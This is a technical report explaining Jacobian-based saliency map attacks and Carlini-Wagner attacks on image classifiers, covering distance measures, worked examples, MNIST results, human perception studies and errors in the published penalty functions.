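# Jacobian-based saliency map attacks and Carlini-Wagner attacks on neural network classifiers

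## Adversarial examples, gradients and measures of distance

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while people still see the original class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to a set of photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

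This report covers two approaches to computing such alterations. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels to their minimum or maximum values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, each using a different measure of distance. Both approaches start from the same description of an image and a network.

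### Images, classifiers and derivatives

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of h by w pixels becomes a vector x with hw entries, each giving the intensity of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has 3hw entries, three per pixel for red, green and blue.

Most experiments on these attacks use one of three public datasets. MNIST consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 784 pixels per image. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, also in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 1,024 pixels and, with three colour channels, 3,072 values. ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, which researchers usually sort into 1,000 classes. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner attacked the Inception v3 network, which takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 values.

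For each image the classifier computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function then turns them into positive probabilities that sum to one:

F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ)

The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 1, the softmax gives about 0.73 and 0.27, whatever the logits are.

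The gradient of an output with respect to the image gives the rate at which that output changes as each input value increases. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses gradients with respect to the image. The Jacobian is the matrix of these image gradients for all the class outputs, with one row per class. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative.

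"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" illustrates the use of the Jacobian on a toy network trained to compute the logical AND of two numbers between 0 and 1, with inputs and output rounded to whole numbers. The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike between the region where the output is near 0 and the region where it is near 1. Close to the spike, the output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both points round to (1, 0), for which the right answer is 0, so the second point is an adversarial example. An attacker can use the spike to find such points.

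Real classifiers have thousands of inputs, which makes the attacker's work easier. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) consider a linear score over n inputs whose weights have average magnitude a. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εan. This increase grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε. They argue that neural networks are linear enough to behave the same way, and that this linearity, rather than extreme nonlinearity, is the main cause of adversarial examples.

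### The attacker's problem

JSMA and the Carlini-Wagner attacks are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute its gradients. The survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), *Adversarial Examples*, says a white-box attacker also knows the training data, but Papernot and colleagues need only the architecture and weights. Carlini and Wagner call the white-box assumption realistic because an attacker without access to the model can train a substitute and attack that. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that they also work on models other than the one they were made for.

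Both attacks are targeted, meaning they succeed only if the classifier outputs a chosen wrong class, t, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target (the average case), the easiest target (the best case) and the hardest target (the worst case).

With x as the original image, δ as the change and D as some measure of distance, the problem is to

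minimise D(x, x + δ), subject to C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form for Euclidean distance, and Papernot and colleagues posed nearly the same problem for a general norm. The condition on the class makes the problem difficult. The label jumps from one class to another, and the network function behind it is neither linear nor convex, so nobody has a practical way to compute the exact minimum for a large network. JSMA instead chooses pixels greedily, and the Carlini-Wagner attacks replace the class condition with a penalty.

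### Three measures of distance

The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any coordinate. Turning one greyscale pixel from fully off to fully on gives a distance of 1 under all three. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.05 gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 1.4 and an L∞ distance of 0.05.

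Papers calculate distortion differently, so their figures may not be directly comparable. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared pixel changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root. For MNIST, multiplying their figures by 28 (the square root of 784) gives the L2 distance. The average distortion of 0.058 they report for a small network is therefore an L2 distance of about 1.6.

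The convention matters more for L0, because in a colour image one can count either altered pixels or altered channel values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours changes, because they do not consider it meaningful to let an attacker change one colour plane but not another. JSMA counts each channel separately, so a pixel that changes in all three colours adds 3 to the total. Carlini and Wagner give results both ways when they compare their attack with JSMA. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) supports counting pixels, on the grounds that a change to any one channel makes the whole pixel look altered.

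The number of altered channel values can differ greatly from the number of altered pixels. *AutoAdversary* (2022) reports an average L0 distance of 320.1 on CIFAR-10 and describes it as 10.42% of the pixels, but that percentage is a share of the 3,072 channel values. If each altered value were in a different pixel, the attack would have changed 31% of the 1,024 pixels.

### Distance and human perception

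None of the three distances measures how different two images look to people. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of an image is almost invisible but produces a large distance under all three. Removing a few important edges can be conspicuous even when the distance is small. L0, unlike the other two, puts no limit on how much a pixel may change. According to *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), the pixels changed by L0 attacks usually differ completely in colour from their neighbours and are easy to spot.

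In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether pixel distances match human perception. Participants looked at photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a change step by step until they just noticed a difference. The analysis included the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check. Under a distance that matched perception, all changes to the same photograph would become noticeable at the same value, but the measured thresholds varied with the type of change. For the cat, the median threshold in L∞ was 35 (on a scale of 0 to 255) when the change filled a small rectangle, and 12 when it filled a large one. For the macaw, the L2 thresholds of two patterns differed by a factor of four.

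One of their comparisons shows that no p-norm exactly matches what people notice. Two changes to the cat photograph each altered 288 red values by equal amounts, so they are equally large under any p-norm. Participants noticed the change at a median strength of 62 when the altered values were scattered over the picture, and at 37 when they were around the eyes. The experiment used only three photographs, and participants could look back at the original, which a real inspector often cannot do, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim of an exact match.

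It is less clear what should replace these distances. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), also based on human judgements, recommends image-quality metrics, but Sen and colleagues found that one such metric, structural similarity, did not fit their data either. A metric can be an improvement without fitting exactly. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still describes the relation between pixel norms and perception as "not straightforward".

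In practice a small distance means a small change, which may still be visible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) used an L∞ limit of 8/255, a common choice, and scored the results on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. The average score was 0.067, close to the 0.074 produced by cropping an image by two pixels and resizing it. On a minority of images, the change was visible on close inspection. Carlini and Wagner take no position on which distance is best, and attack under all three because earlier work used them.

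### A two-feature example

Which change is smallest depends on the distance measure, as an example with two input values shows. Suppose, ignoring the limits on pixel values for now, that there are two classes and the target's logit is 1 lower than the other. Suppose also that the network is linear near the image, so that a change δ = (δ₁, δ₂) reduces the gap by 3δ₁ + δ₂. The two classes tie when 3δ₁ + δ₂ = 1, and a slightly larger value produces the target class.

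Under L2, the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, which here is along the gradient (3, 1). The change that just reaches the boundary is (0.3, 0.1), with length 1/√10, or about 0.316. Under L∞, if neither value may move by more than ε, it is best to move both by ε. This closes 4ε of the gap of 1, so ε must be 0.25. Under L0, changing one value is enough, because moving the first by 1/3 reaches the boundary.

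| Change (δ₁, δ₂) | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 2 | 0.316 | 0.3 |
| (0.25, 0.25) | 2 | 0.354 | 0.25 |
| (1/3, 0) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Changing only the second value, by a full 1, would give the same L0 distance of 1 as the much smaller change in the table.

The limits on pixel values can change these answers. If the first value is already 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2, which closes 0.6 of the gap, and the second value has to close the remaining 0.4. Changing one value is then enough only if the second starts at 0 and can move through the whole range.

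### Earlier attacks

Szegedy and colleagues used a version of L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, that keeps pixel values within their limits. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the target class. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, typically the negative logarithm of the class's probability. They repeated the search with different weights to find the smallest change that succeeded. The method produced adversarial examples for every image they tried, but it is slow, and it only approximates the minimum because the loss is not convex.

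The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one gradient. It moves every input value by the same amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss J of the true class y:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

A targeted version steps against the gradient of the target's loss. In the two-feature example, with ε = 0.25, it lands exactly on the L∞ minimum because the network there is linear. On MNIST, also with ε = 0.25, it gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a deeper network one of 89.4%. A quarter of the intensity range is a large change, but MNIST digits remain legible because nearly all their pixels are either ink or blank.

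Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with many small ones, clipping the image after each step so that every value stays within the valid range and within ε of the original. Carlini and Wagner's restatement of the rule clips the step instead. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also gave a targeted version that aims for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. On Inception v3, the single-step method cut accuracy roughly in half even at the smallest ε, but accuracy fell little further until ε passed 32 on the scale of 0 to 255. The iterative methods made the network misclassify images more often, with finer changes.

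DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), is an untargeted attack for L2. It treats the network as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest class boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. For a linear classifier with two classes, the first step gives the smallest change that reaches the boundary, (0.3, 0.1) in the example above, but there is no such guarantee for a real network. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's changes averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 length, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for fast gradient sign. DeepFool took about a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than 50 seconds. The comparison with fast gradient sign is somewhat unfair because that method was not designed to keep L2 small.

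### Smallest change or fixed budget

L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attacks are minimal-distortion attacks, which look for the smallest change that succeeds. Fast gradient sign and its iterative form are fixed-budget attacks, in which the attacker sets a limit ε in advance and looks for any change within it that succeeds. In the two-feature example, an L∞ budget of 0.2 closes at most 0.8 of the gap, so the attack fails. A budget of 0.3 closes 1.2, which puts the target class 0.2 ahead. A minimal-distortion attack would stop at 0.25, where the target class has almost no lead. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a trade-off between the size of the change and the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

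Researchers usually report a fixed-budget attack by its success rate, the share of images on which it succeeds within ε, and a minimal-distortion attack by the mean or median distance it needs. Minimal-distortion results carry more information because they can be used to calculate the success rate at any budget chosen afterwards, as *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes. A fixed-budget run gives the success rate at only one value of ε. *σ-zero* (2024), which presents a later L0 attack, converts minimal-distortion results to a success rate by discarding every adversarial example that exceeds the budget.

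Any attack that succeeds at distance d proves only that the smallest adversarial change is no larger than d. If an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded, so the failure proves nothing about the network. Ruling out adversarial examples within a given distance requires a mathematical proof, which Carlini and Wagner describe as substantially harder to obtain in practice than an attack.

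## How the Jacobian-based saliency map attack selects and saturates pixels

JSMA starts from the original image and builds up its change gradually. In the version that Papernot and colleagues ran on MNIST, each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels by how much raising both would help the target class against the other classes.
3. Raise both pixels of the best pair to 1, the maximum value.
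4. Remove those two pixels from the search.

The attack succeeds as soon as the network outputs the target class. It fails if it first reaches a limit on the number of changed pixels or runs out of pixels to search.

The attacker limits how many pixels can change to a percentage Υ of the image. Each iteration changes two of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so the maximum number of iterations is 784 · Υ / (2 · 100), rounded down. A limit of 14.5% allows 56 iterations, or 112 pixels.

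Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian layer by layer, starting at the input. In the first hidden layer, the derivative of a neuron's output with respect to a pixel is the weight that connects them, multiplied by the slope of the neuron's activation function. They then use the chain rule to compute each layer's derivatives from those of the previous layer, up to the class outputs. The method works for any network without cycles whose activation functions are differentiable. The derivatives describe the network only near the current image, so the attack recomputes them after every change.

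### The saliency map

Saliency maps began as a way of visualising which parts of an image most affect a network's prediction. Papernot and colleagues adapted them into adversarial saliency maps, which show an attacker which pixels to change. For a single pixel i and a target class t, the map uses two numbers from the Jacobian:

αᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ

βᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all classes j other than t

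Here αᵢ is the rate at which the target's logit rises as the pixel gets brighter, and βᵢ is the rate at which the other logits rise, added together. The score is

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0, and αᵢ · |βᵢ| otherwise.

The condition on α rules out pixels that would lower the target's logit, and the condition on β rules out pixels that would raise the sum of the other logits, although some of those logits may still rise individually. Among the pixels that pass, the product favours those with a sizeable effect on both the target's logit and the sum of the others. For example, a pixel with α = 10 and β = −0.1 scores 1, while a pixel with α = 2 and β = −2 scores 4.

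A second map finds pixels to darken. Lowering a pixel has the opposite effect to raising it, so both conditions change direction:

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if αᵢ > 0 or βᵢ < 0, and |αᵢ| · βᵢ otherwise.

The rest of the loop stays the same, except that the attack sets the chosen pixels to 0. The attacker has to decide at the start whether to raise or lower pixels. A variant in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) removes this restriction.

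### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions. The condition on β is especially strict because β sums the effects on all the other classes. Suppose raising a pixel increases the target's logit at a rate of 3 and each of the nine other logits at a rate of 1. The target's logit rises faster than any other, but β is 9, so the pixel's saliency score is zero.

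The attack therefore applies the conditions to pairs. For pixels p and q it adds the two values of α and the two values of β, and it picks the pair with the largest −α · β among those with α > 0 and β < 0. One pixel can then make up for a small defect in the other, as in this example from Papernot and colleagues:

| Pixels raised | α | β | Meets both conditions? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ alone | 5 | 0.1 | No, because β > 0 | 0 |
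| p₂ alone | −0.5 | −6 | No, because α < 0 | 0 |
| p₁ and p₂ | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes | 26.55 |

Pixel p₁ strongly raises the target logit but also slightly raises the total of the other logits. Pixel p₂ sharply lowers the other logits but also slightly lowers the target logit. A search over single pixels would discard both, but as a pair they score 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups would allow more combinations, but the number of groups to check grows quickly with their size.

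### Why the attack saturates pixels

Since L0 ignores how far each pixel moves, taking a chosen pixel to its limit adds nothing to the distance. It usually also moves the input closer to the target class, provided the derivatives keep their signs along the way. Papernot and colleagues set the step size θ to +1, which takes any pixel to its maximum. They found that the attack had to change more pixels when θ was smaller or negative.

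Full steps also simplify the search. Each iteration saturates two pixels, and the attack removes them from the search because they cannot increase further. With a smaller θ, the attack might have to choose the same pixel several times before saturating it.

The drawback is that a derivative measures the effect of a very small change, while a step of 1 covers the whole range of intensities. The score also doesn't account for how much room a pixel has left to increase. A pixel at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, yet it gets the same score as a black pixel with the same derivatives. One of the modified attacks in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) therefore multiplies each derivative by the remaining room.

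The original algorithm starts with every pixel in the search, including those that are already white, so it can waste part of an iteration on a pixel that cannot change. The open-source library adversarial-attacks-pytorch avoids this by excluding from the start any pixels at or above 0.99 when it raises pixel values, and any at or below 0.01 when it lowers them.

### Logits or probabilities

The formulas in the original paper use F, the network's output, but in their experiments Papernot and colleagues took derivatives one layer earlier, at the logits. They explain that the softmax produces extreme derivative values, which make the saliency map less accurate, and that they got better results with the logits.

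Logits also have an algebraic advantage over softmax probabilities. These probabilities always sum to one, so their derivatives with respect to any pixel sum to zero, which means that β = −α. The two sign conditions then reduce to α > 0 and the score becomes α², so the other classes contribute no separate information.

With probabilities, searching over pairs is also pointless, because the pair with the largest α is always the two pixels with the largest individual derivatives, which a computer can find without comparing pairs. The worked example above could not arise with probabilities, because 5 and 0.1 do not sum to zero.

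Carlini and Wagner named the two versions JSMA-Z, which uses logits, and JSMA-F, which uses softmax outputs. Papernot and colleagues first presented the attack in the JSMA-Z form and switched to JSMA-F when they tested defensive distillation, as they told Carlini and Wagner privately. The names can be confusing because the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) uses a plus or minus sign to show whether the attack raises or lowers pixels. Its "JSMA-F" is an attack that uses softmax outputs and lowers pixels.

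Later tests only partly support the claim that logits work better. With random targets on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that JSMA-Z changed 58 values on average, compared with 110 for JSMA-F. On MNIST, JSMA-Z changed more pixels than JSMA-F, 56 compared with 45.

JSMA-Z gives every rival class the same weight, however improbable, and this weakness may help to explain the MNIST result. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a pixel that would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. The increase for the least likely class would hardly affect the probabilities, but JSMA-Z would not change the pixel. Carlini and Wagner call it "perhaps surprising" that the attack works on ordinary networks at all.

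Combey and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an image to which the network gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for three classes and zero for the rest. The attacker's target is the class at 0.49. Only the class at 0.5 matters much among the others, because the class at 0.01 can hardly fall further and the rest cannot fall at all. JSMA-Z nevertheless counts the derivatives of all the non-target classes equally.

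The equal weighting can also lead the attack to choose a harmful pixel. The derivative of the target's log-probability shows why:

∂ log Fₜ/∂xᵢ = (1 − Fₜ) · ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ − the sum of Fₖ · ∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ over all classes k other than t

The formula weights the logit derivative of each class other than the target by that class's probability. Suppose that the current class has a probability of 0.9, the target has 0.1 and the eight other digits have almost none. Raising one pixel increases the current class's logit at a rate of 2 and the target's at a rate of 1, and lowers the other eight at a combined rate of 5. For JSMA-Z, α is 1 and β is 2 − 5 = −3, so the pixel passes both conditions with a score of 3. But by the formula, the target's log-probability changes at a rate of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.9, so raising the pixel makes the target less likely.

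JSMA-F avoids this fault. The derivative of Fₜ is the expression above times Fₜ, and Fₜ is the same for every pixel, so JSMA-F ranks pixels by how fast they raise the target's log-probability. But it can fail when Fₜ is so small that the computer rounds all the derivatives to zero, as happens on defensively distilled networks.

### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet, an early design for reading handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, then a layer of 500 neurons and a softmax over the ten digits. It classified 99.41% of the test set correctly.

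In one test, the attack was used to turn one image of each digit into each of the nine other digits, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded. They changed between 0.26% of the pixels (a single pair) and 13.78% (108 pixels), with an average of 4.06%.

The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets. With nine targets per image, this made 270,000 attempts. The limit was 14.5% because higher limits did not noticeably increase the success rate. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and the rate was almost the same in all three sets. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. The average over all attempts was 4.44%.

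Lowering pixels worked less well. It also succeeded on all 90 pairs in the ten-image trial, but in a larger test it succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The successful attempts changed 3.62% of the pixels on average, slightly less than for raising pixels. However, this comparison is biased in favor of lowering pixels, because the average excludes the failed attempts, which were probably the harder ones.

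Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information from the image, which makes the target class harder for the network to recognise. A simpler explanation is that most of an MNIST image is already black. An attack that can only darken pixels has far fewer it can change, and it cannot add a missing stroke.

The later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, repeated both the pixel-raising and pixel-lowering attacks on MNIST with softmax outputs. Raising pixels changed 34.8 of them on average, or 4.4%, which the review presents as confirmation of the original figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the review counted only the target that took the fewest iterations for each image, while Papernot and colleagues averaged over all nine. An attack that needs 34.8 pixels for the easiest target would need more for a typical one. Lowering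 pixels succeeded on every image in the review and changed 32.1 pixels on average, which suggests that it can usually reach at least one wrong class, even if it can't reach many others.

Carlini and Wagner's averages of 45 and 56 pixels for random targets are also higher than the original 32. One likely reason is that they included every success, however many pixels it took, while in the original experiment attempts that reached 112 pixels without success counted as failures and were left out of the average. The networks and implementations also differed. The 4.02% figure is therefore best read as the result for one network under a 112-pixel limit.

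In a preliminary test, Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 adversarial examples to the training data and trained the network again. The attack's success rate on the new network was 7.2% lower, and the average number of changed pixels was 37.5% higher.

### Which digits were hard

The attack's success rate varied with both the source digit and the target digit. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to get misclassified as another digit, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Targets with low success rates also required changing the most pixels when the attack did succeed.

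Much of this pattern fits the fact that the attack could only brighten pixels. A 1 or a 7 consists of one or two strokes, so adding ink can turn a 1 into almost any digit but can't turn an 8 into a 1. Papernot and colleagues give a different explanation, based on how the probabilities changed during the attack. In the hard cases, the attack needed more pixels to stop the network from classifying the image as the original digit, but after that it needed about as many to reach the target as in the easier cases. They connect this with the network being more confident about some digits than others. The two explanations are compatible, since a network may be confident about an 8 because extra ink rarely makes an 8 look like another digit.

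To compare pairs of digits more carefully, the authors defined the hardness of turning source digit s into target digit t as

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ,

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that rate. They estimated the integral by running the attack under nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. A pair of digits gets a high value if the attack needs many pixels to reach each level of success. The measure makes sense only if the attack eventually succeeds on nearly every image. If it never succeeded for some pair, τ would stay at zero and so would H, and an impossible target would look like the easiest of all.

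Calculating hardness requires thousands of attacks, so "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" also proposes a quick estimate for a single image, called the adversarial distance. It is one minus the share of entries in the first saliency map that are above zero. If few pixels, or in practice few pairs, meet the two conditions in that map, the distance is close to 1 and the image should be hard to attack. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances for the different pairs of digits showed a pattern similar to that of the hardness values, but the paper bases this comparison on two plots and does not report a correlation. The estimate also ignores the size of the scores, so a highly effective pair counts the same as one that barely meets the conditions.

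### Tests with human participants

Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test whether people still read the altered digits correctly. Participants were asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one.

Participants recognised 97.4% of unaltered MNIST images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When the attack had raised up to 14.29% of an image's pixels to the maximum value, they recognised 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. When it had raised more than 14.29% of the pixels, they named only 71% correctly.

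The value of 14.29% corresponds to 112 pixels, the number that the 14.5% limit allows. Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes 112 pixels as the point at which the change becomes detectable. The data support a weaker claim, because the original study grouped the images into five ranges of distortion, and the highest ran from 14.29% to 100%. Recognition was clearly worse in that range as a whole, but the results do not show where within it the decline began.

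The participants also never had to say whether an image looked altered. Papernot and colleagues conclude that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but their questions measured only whether participants could still read the digit. White specks on a black background can be obvious without making a 3 illegible. The researchers also found that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always larger in their adversarial images than in normal ones. A simple program could therefore have detected the changes in this dataset, although they caution that the method may not work elsewhere.

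In a further test, participants recognised the digits about as well as in the original images when the attack changed pixel values by at most 0.7 in either direction. With full steps, they named about 90% correctly. Smaller steps keep the digits slightly easier to read, but the attack then has to change more pixels.

The definition of an adversarial example requires that people can still read the digit, and the average successful attack stayed far below 14.29%. There is good evidence that JSMA's MNIST examples keep their original meaning for most people, but the study does not establish that the changes are hard to see.

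### Greedy choices

Papernot and colleagues describe their algorithm as a best-first search "without backtracking". In each iteration it uses a newly computed Jacobian to choose the pair of pixels that looks best at that point, and it never restores a pixel to its original value. If later changes make an earlier one unnecessary, the earlier change stays in the image and still counts towards the L0 distance.

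Because the attack selects pixels in pairs, it changes two even when one more would be enough to reach the target. Its first pair may also be a poor choice, because the score measures only the pair's immediate effect, not how well the two pixels would work with others chosen later.

JSMA can therefore change many more pixels than the minimum. The original paper mentions that an attacker who cares about one particular image could try to reduce the change afterwards. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts by allowing all pixels to change, then rules out those that matter least, and it finds smaller changes.

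### The cost of searching pairs

JSMA is fast on small images. Papernot and colleagues produced each adversarial MNIST example in less than a second on a machine with a GPU. Combey and colleagues report that a public implementation produced nine examples in two seconds on a dual-core laptop. Carlini and Wagner made that implementation 50 times faster without reducing its accuracy.

The computation needed rises steeply with image size, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of input values. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs, because JSMA treats every colour channel as a separate input. For the Inception network's images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, Carlini and Wagner estimate 2³⁶ operations per iteration. This is about 70 billion, roughly the square of the image's 268,203 input values, and more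 than 100,000 times the corresponding number for MNIST. An attack on an image of that size may also need many more iterations.

Storing a 32-bit score for every entry in such a table of pairs would also take nearly 290 gigabytes of memory. *FastJSMA* (2025) reports that the ordinary attack runs out of memory on ImageNet, and presents a faster variant that does run there.

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner tried the obvious remedy of scoring single pixels instead of pairs. The success rate fell dramatically, so they recorded both JSMA-Z and JSMA-F as failing on every image. In their shorter 2016 paper, a modified attack that used softmax outputs worked as well on MNIST with single pixels as with pairs, and scoring single pixels took several hundred times less computation.

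The algebra of the softmax explains the MNIST result, because with probabilities the best pair is the two best single pixels. The computation needed for the pair search is therefore an obstacle only for JSMA-Z. JSMA-F could make the same choices on ImageNet by sorting the pixels, although it might still have to change too many of them to be useful. Carlini and Wagner's result shows that the standard implementation is impractical on large images. They do not say which version they used when they removed the pair search, so the result does not show how well JSMA-F would do there with a faster search.

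## The Carlini-Wagner attack for Euclidean distance

Unlike JSMA, which changes two pixels at a time and never undoes a change, the Carlini-Wagner attack for L2 distance can adjust every pixel at every step. It combines the size of the change and a penalty for missing the target class into a single quantity, then reduces that quantity by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The earlier L-BFGS attack took a similar approach. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidate penalties by experiment to find a better one.

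### Replacing the class condition with a penalty

Because the label changes in jumps, the condition C(x + δ) = t gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition with a function f that is at most zero exactly when the network outputs the target class. They then move f into the quantity to be minimised:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ), subject to x + δ ∈ [0,1]ⁿ.

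The constant c > 0 sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target compared with keeping the change small. For the L2 attack, D is the squared L2 distance.

The two-feature example shows what c does. The target's logit starts 1 below the other, and a change (δ₁, δ₂) closes 3δ₁ + δ₂ of the gap. Let f be the gap that remains, or zero once the gap has closed. The attack then minimises

δ₁² + δ₂² + c · max(1 − 3δ₁ − δ₂, 0).

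While the gap is open, the derivatives of this expression are 2δ₁ − 3c and 2δ₂ − c. Both are zero at δ = (1.5c, 0.5c), which closes 5c of the gap. If c is below 0.2, the minimum therefore falls short of the boundary. With c = 0.1, for example, it is (0.15, 0.05), which closes only half the gap. At c = 0.2 the minimum is (0.3, 0.1), the nearest point on the boundary. It stays there for any larger c, because f is zero beyond the boundary and a larger change would only add distance.

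This works because f stops falling at zero. If f kept falling beyond the boundary, a large c would push the solution further into the target class.

In January 2024, a user asked on the Issues page of the released code why the distance term is squared. The example suggests a reason. Each unit moved along the gradient adds 1 to the plain L2 distance and closes √10 of the gap. With the plain distance, the best solution would therefore be no change for c below 1/√10 (about 0.316) and the full change for any c above that. The plain distance also has no gradient at δ = 0, where the attack would naturally start. The squared distance has zero gradient there, so any positive c produces some movement. Squaring does not change which adversarial example is closest.

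### Seven candidate functions

The published paper lists seven versions of f, in three families. In the formulas below, (e)⁺ means the larger of e and 0, and softplus(e) = log(1 + exp(e)) is a smooth approximation of it. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log Fₜ for the target.

| Family | Function as printed |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and log-probability | f₁ = −loss(x′) + 1 |
| | f₅ = −log(2Fₜ − 2) |
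| Probability | f₂ = (max Fᵢ − Fₜ)⁺ |
| | f₃ = softplus(max Fᵢ − Fₜ) − log 2 |
| | f₄ = (0.5 − Fₜ)⁺ |
| Logit difference | f₆ = (max Zᵢ − Zₜ)⁺ |
| | f₇ = softplus(max Zᵢ − Zₜ) − log 2 |

Each maximum runs over all classes i other than t. f₂ measures how far the highest probability among these classes exceeds the target's probability, and f₆ measures the same difference in logits. The softplus versions, f₃ and f₇, smooth out the corner at the boundary, and subtracting log 2 makes them zero when the target ties with the highest-scoring other class. The function f₄ is stricter than necessary because it stays positive until the target's probability reaches 0.5, although a target at 0.4 is already the predicted class when two other classes are at 0.3.

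As printed, f₁ and f₅ do not meet the paper's condition. Writing out the loss gives f₁ = 1 + log Fₜ, which is 1 when the network gives the target a probability of 1 and falls without limit as that probability approaches 0, so minimising it would drive the image away from the target. The formula for f₅ takes the logarithm of 2Fₜ − 2, which is never positive because a probability cannot exceed 1, so f₅ has no real value for any image.

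In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) admits that two of the equations are wrong. He says that rescaling constants would fix them and that the final attack does not use them. He does not say which two he means, but the obvious candidates are f₁ and f₅.

The released code does not show which formulas the experiment used. Carlini (2016) includes a solver for the L2 problem in *l0_attack.py*, but it computes only the logit difference. An earlier version of the paper defined the functions for untargeted attacks, using the probability Fₛ of the original class s. In that version, f₁ was 1 minus the cross-entropy loss for s, and f₅ was −log(2 − 2Fₛ). Both correctly decrease as the original class becomes less likely. Carlini and Wagner probably introduced the errors when they rewrote the functions for targeted attacks.

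The most natural correction, replacing 1 − Fₛ with Fₜ, turns f₅ into −log(2Fₜ), which is the target's cross-entropy loss minus log 2. A corrected f₁ would differ from this only by a constant, so the two should perform identically, but the published comparison gives different results for them. The experiment cannot have used f₁ as printed, because the attack with f₁ always succeeded. It is therefore unclear which formula produced the published results for cross-entropy.

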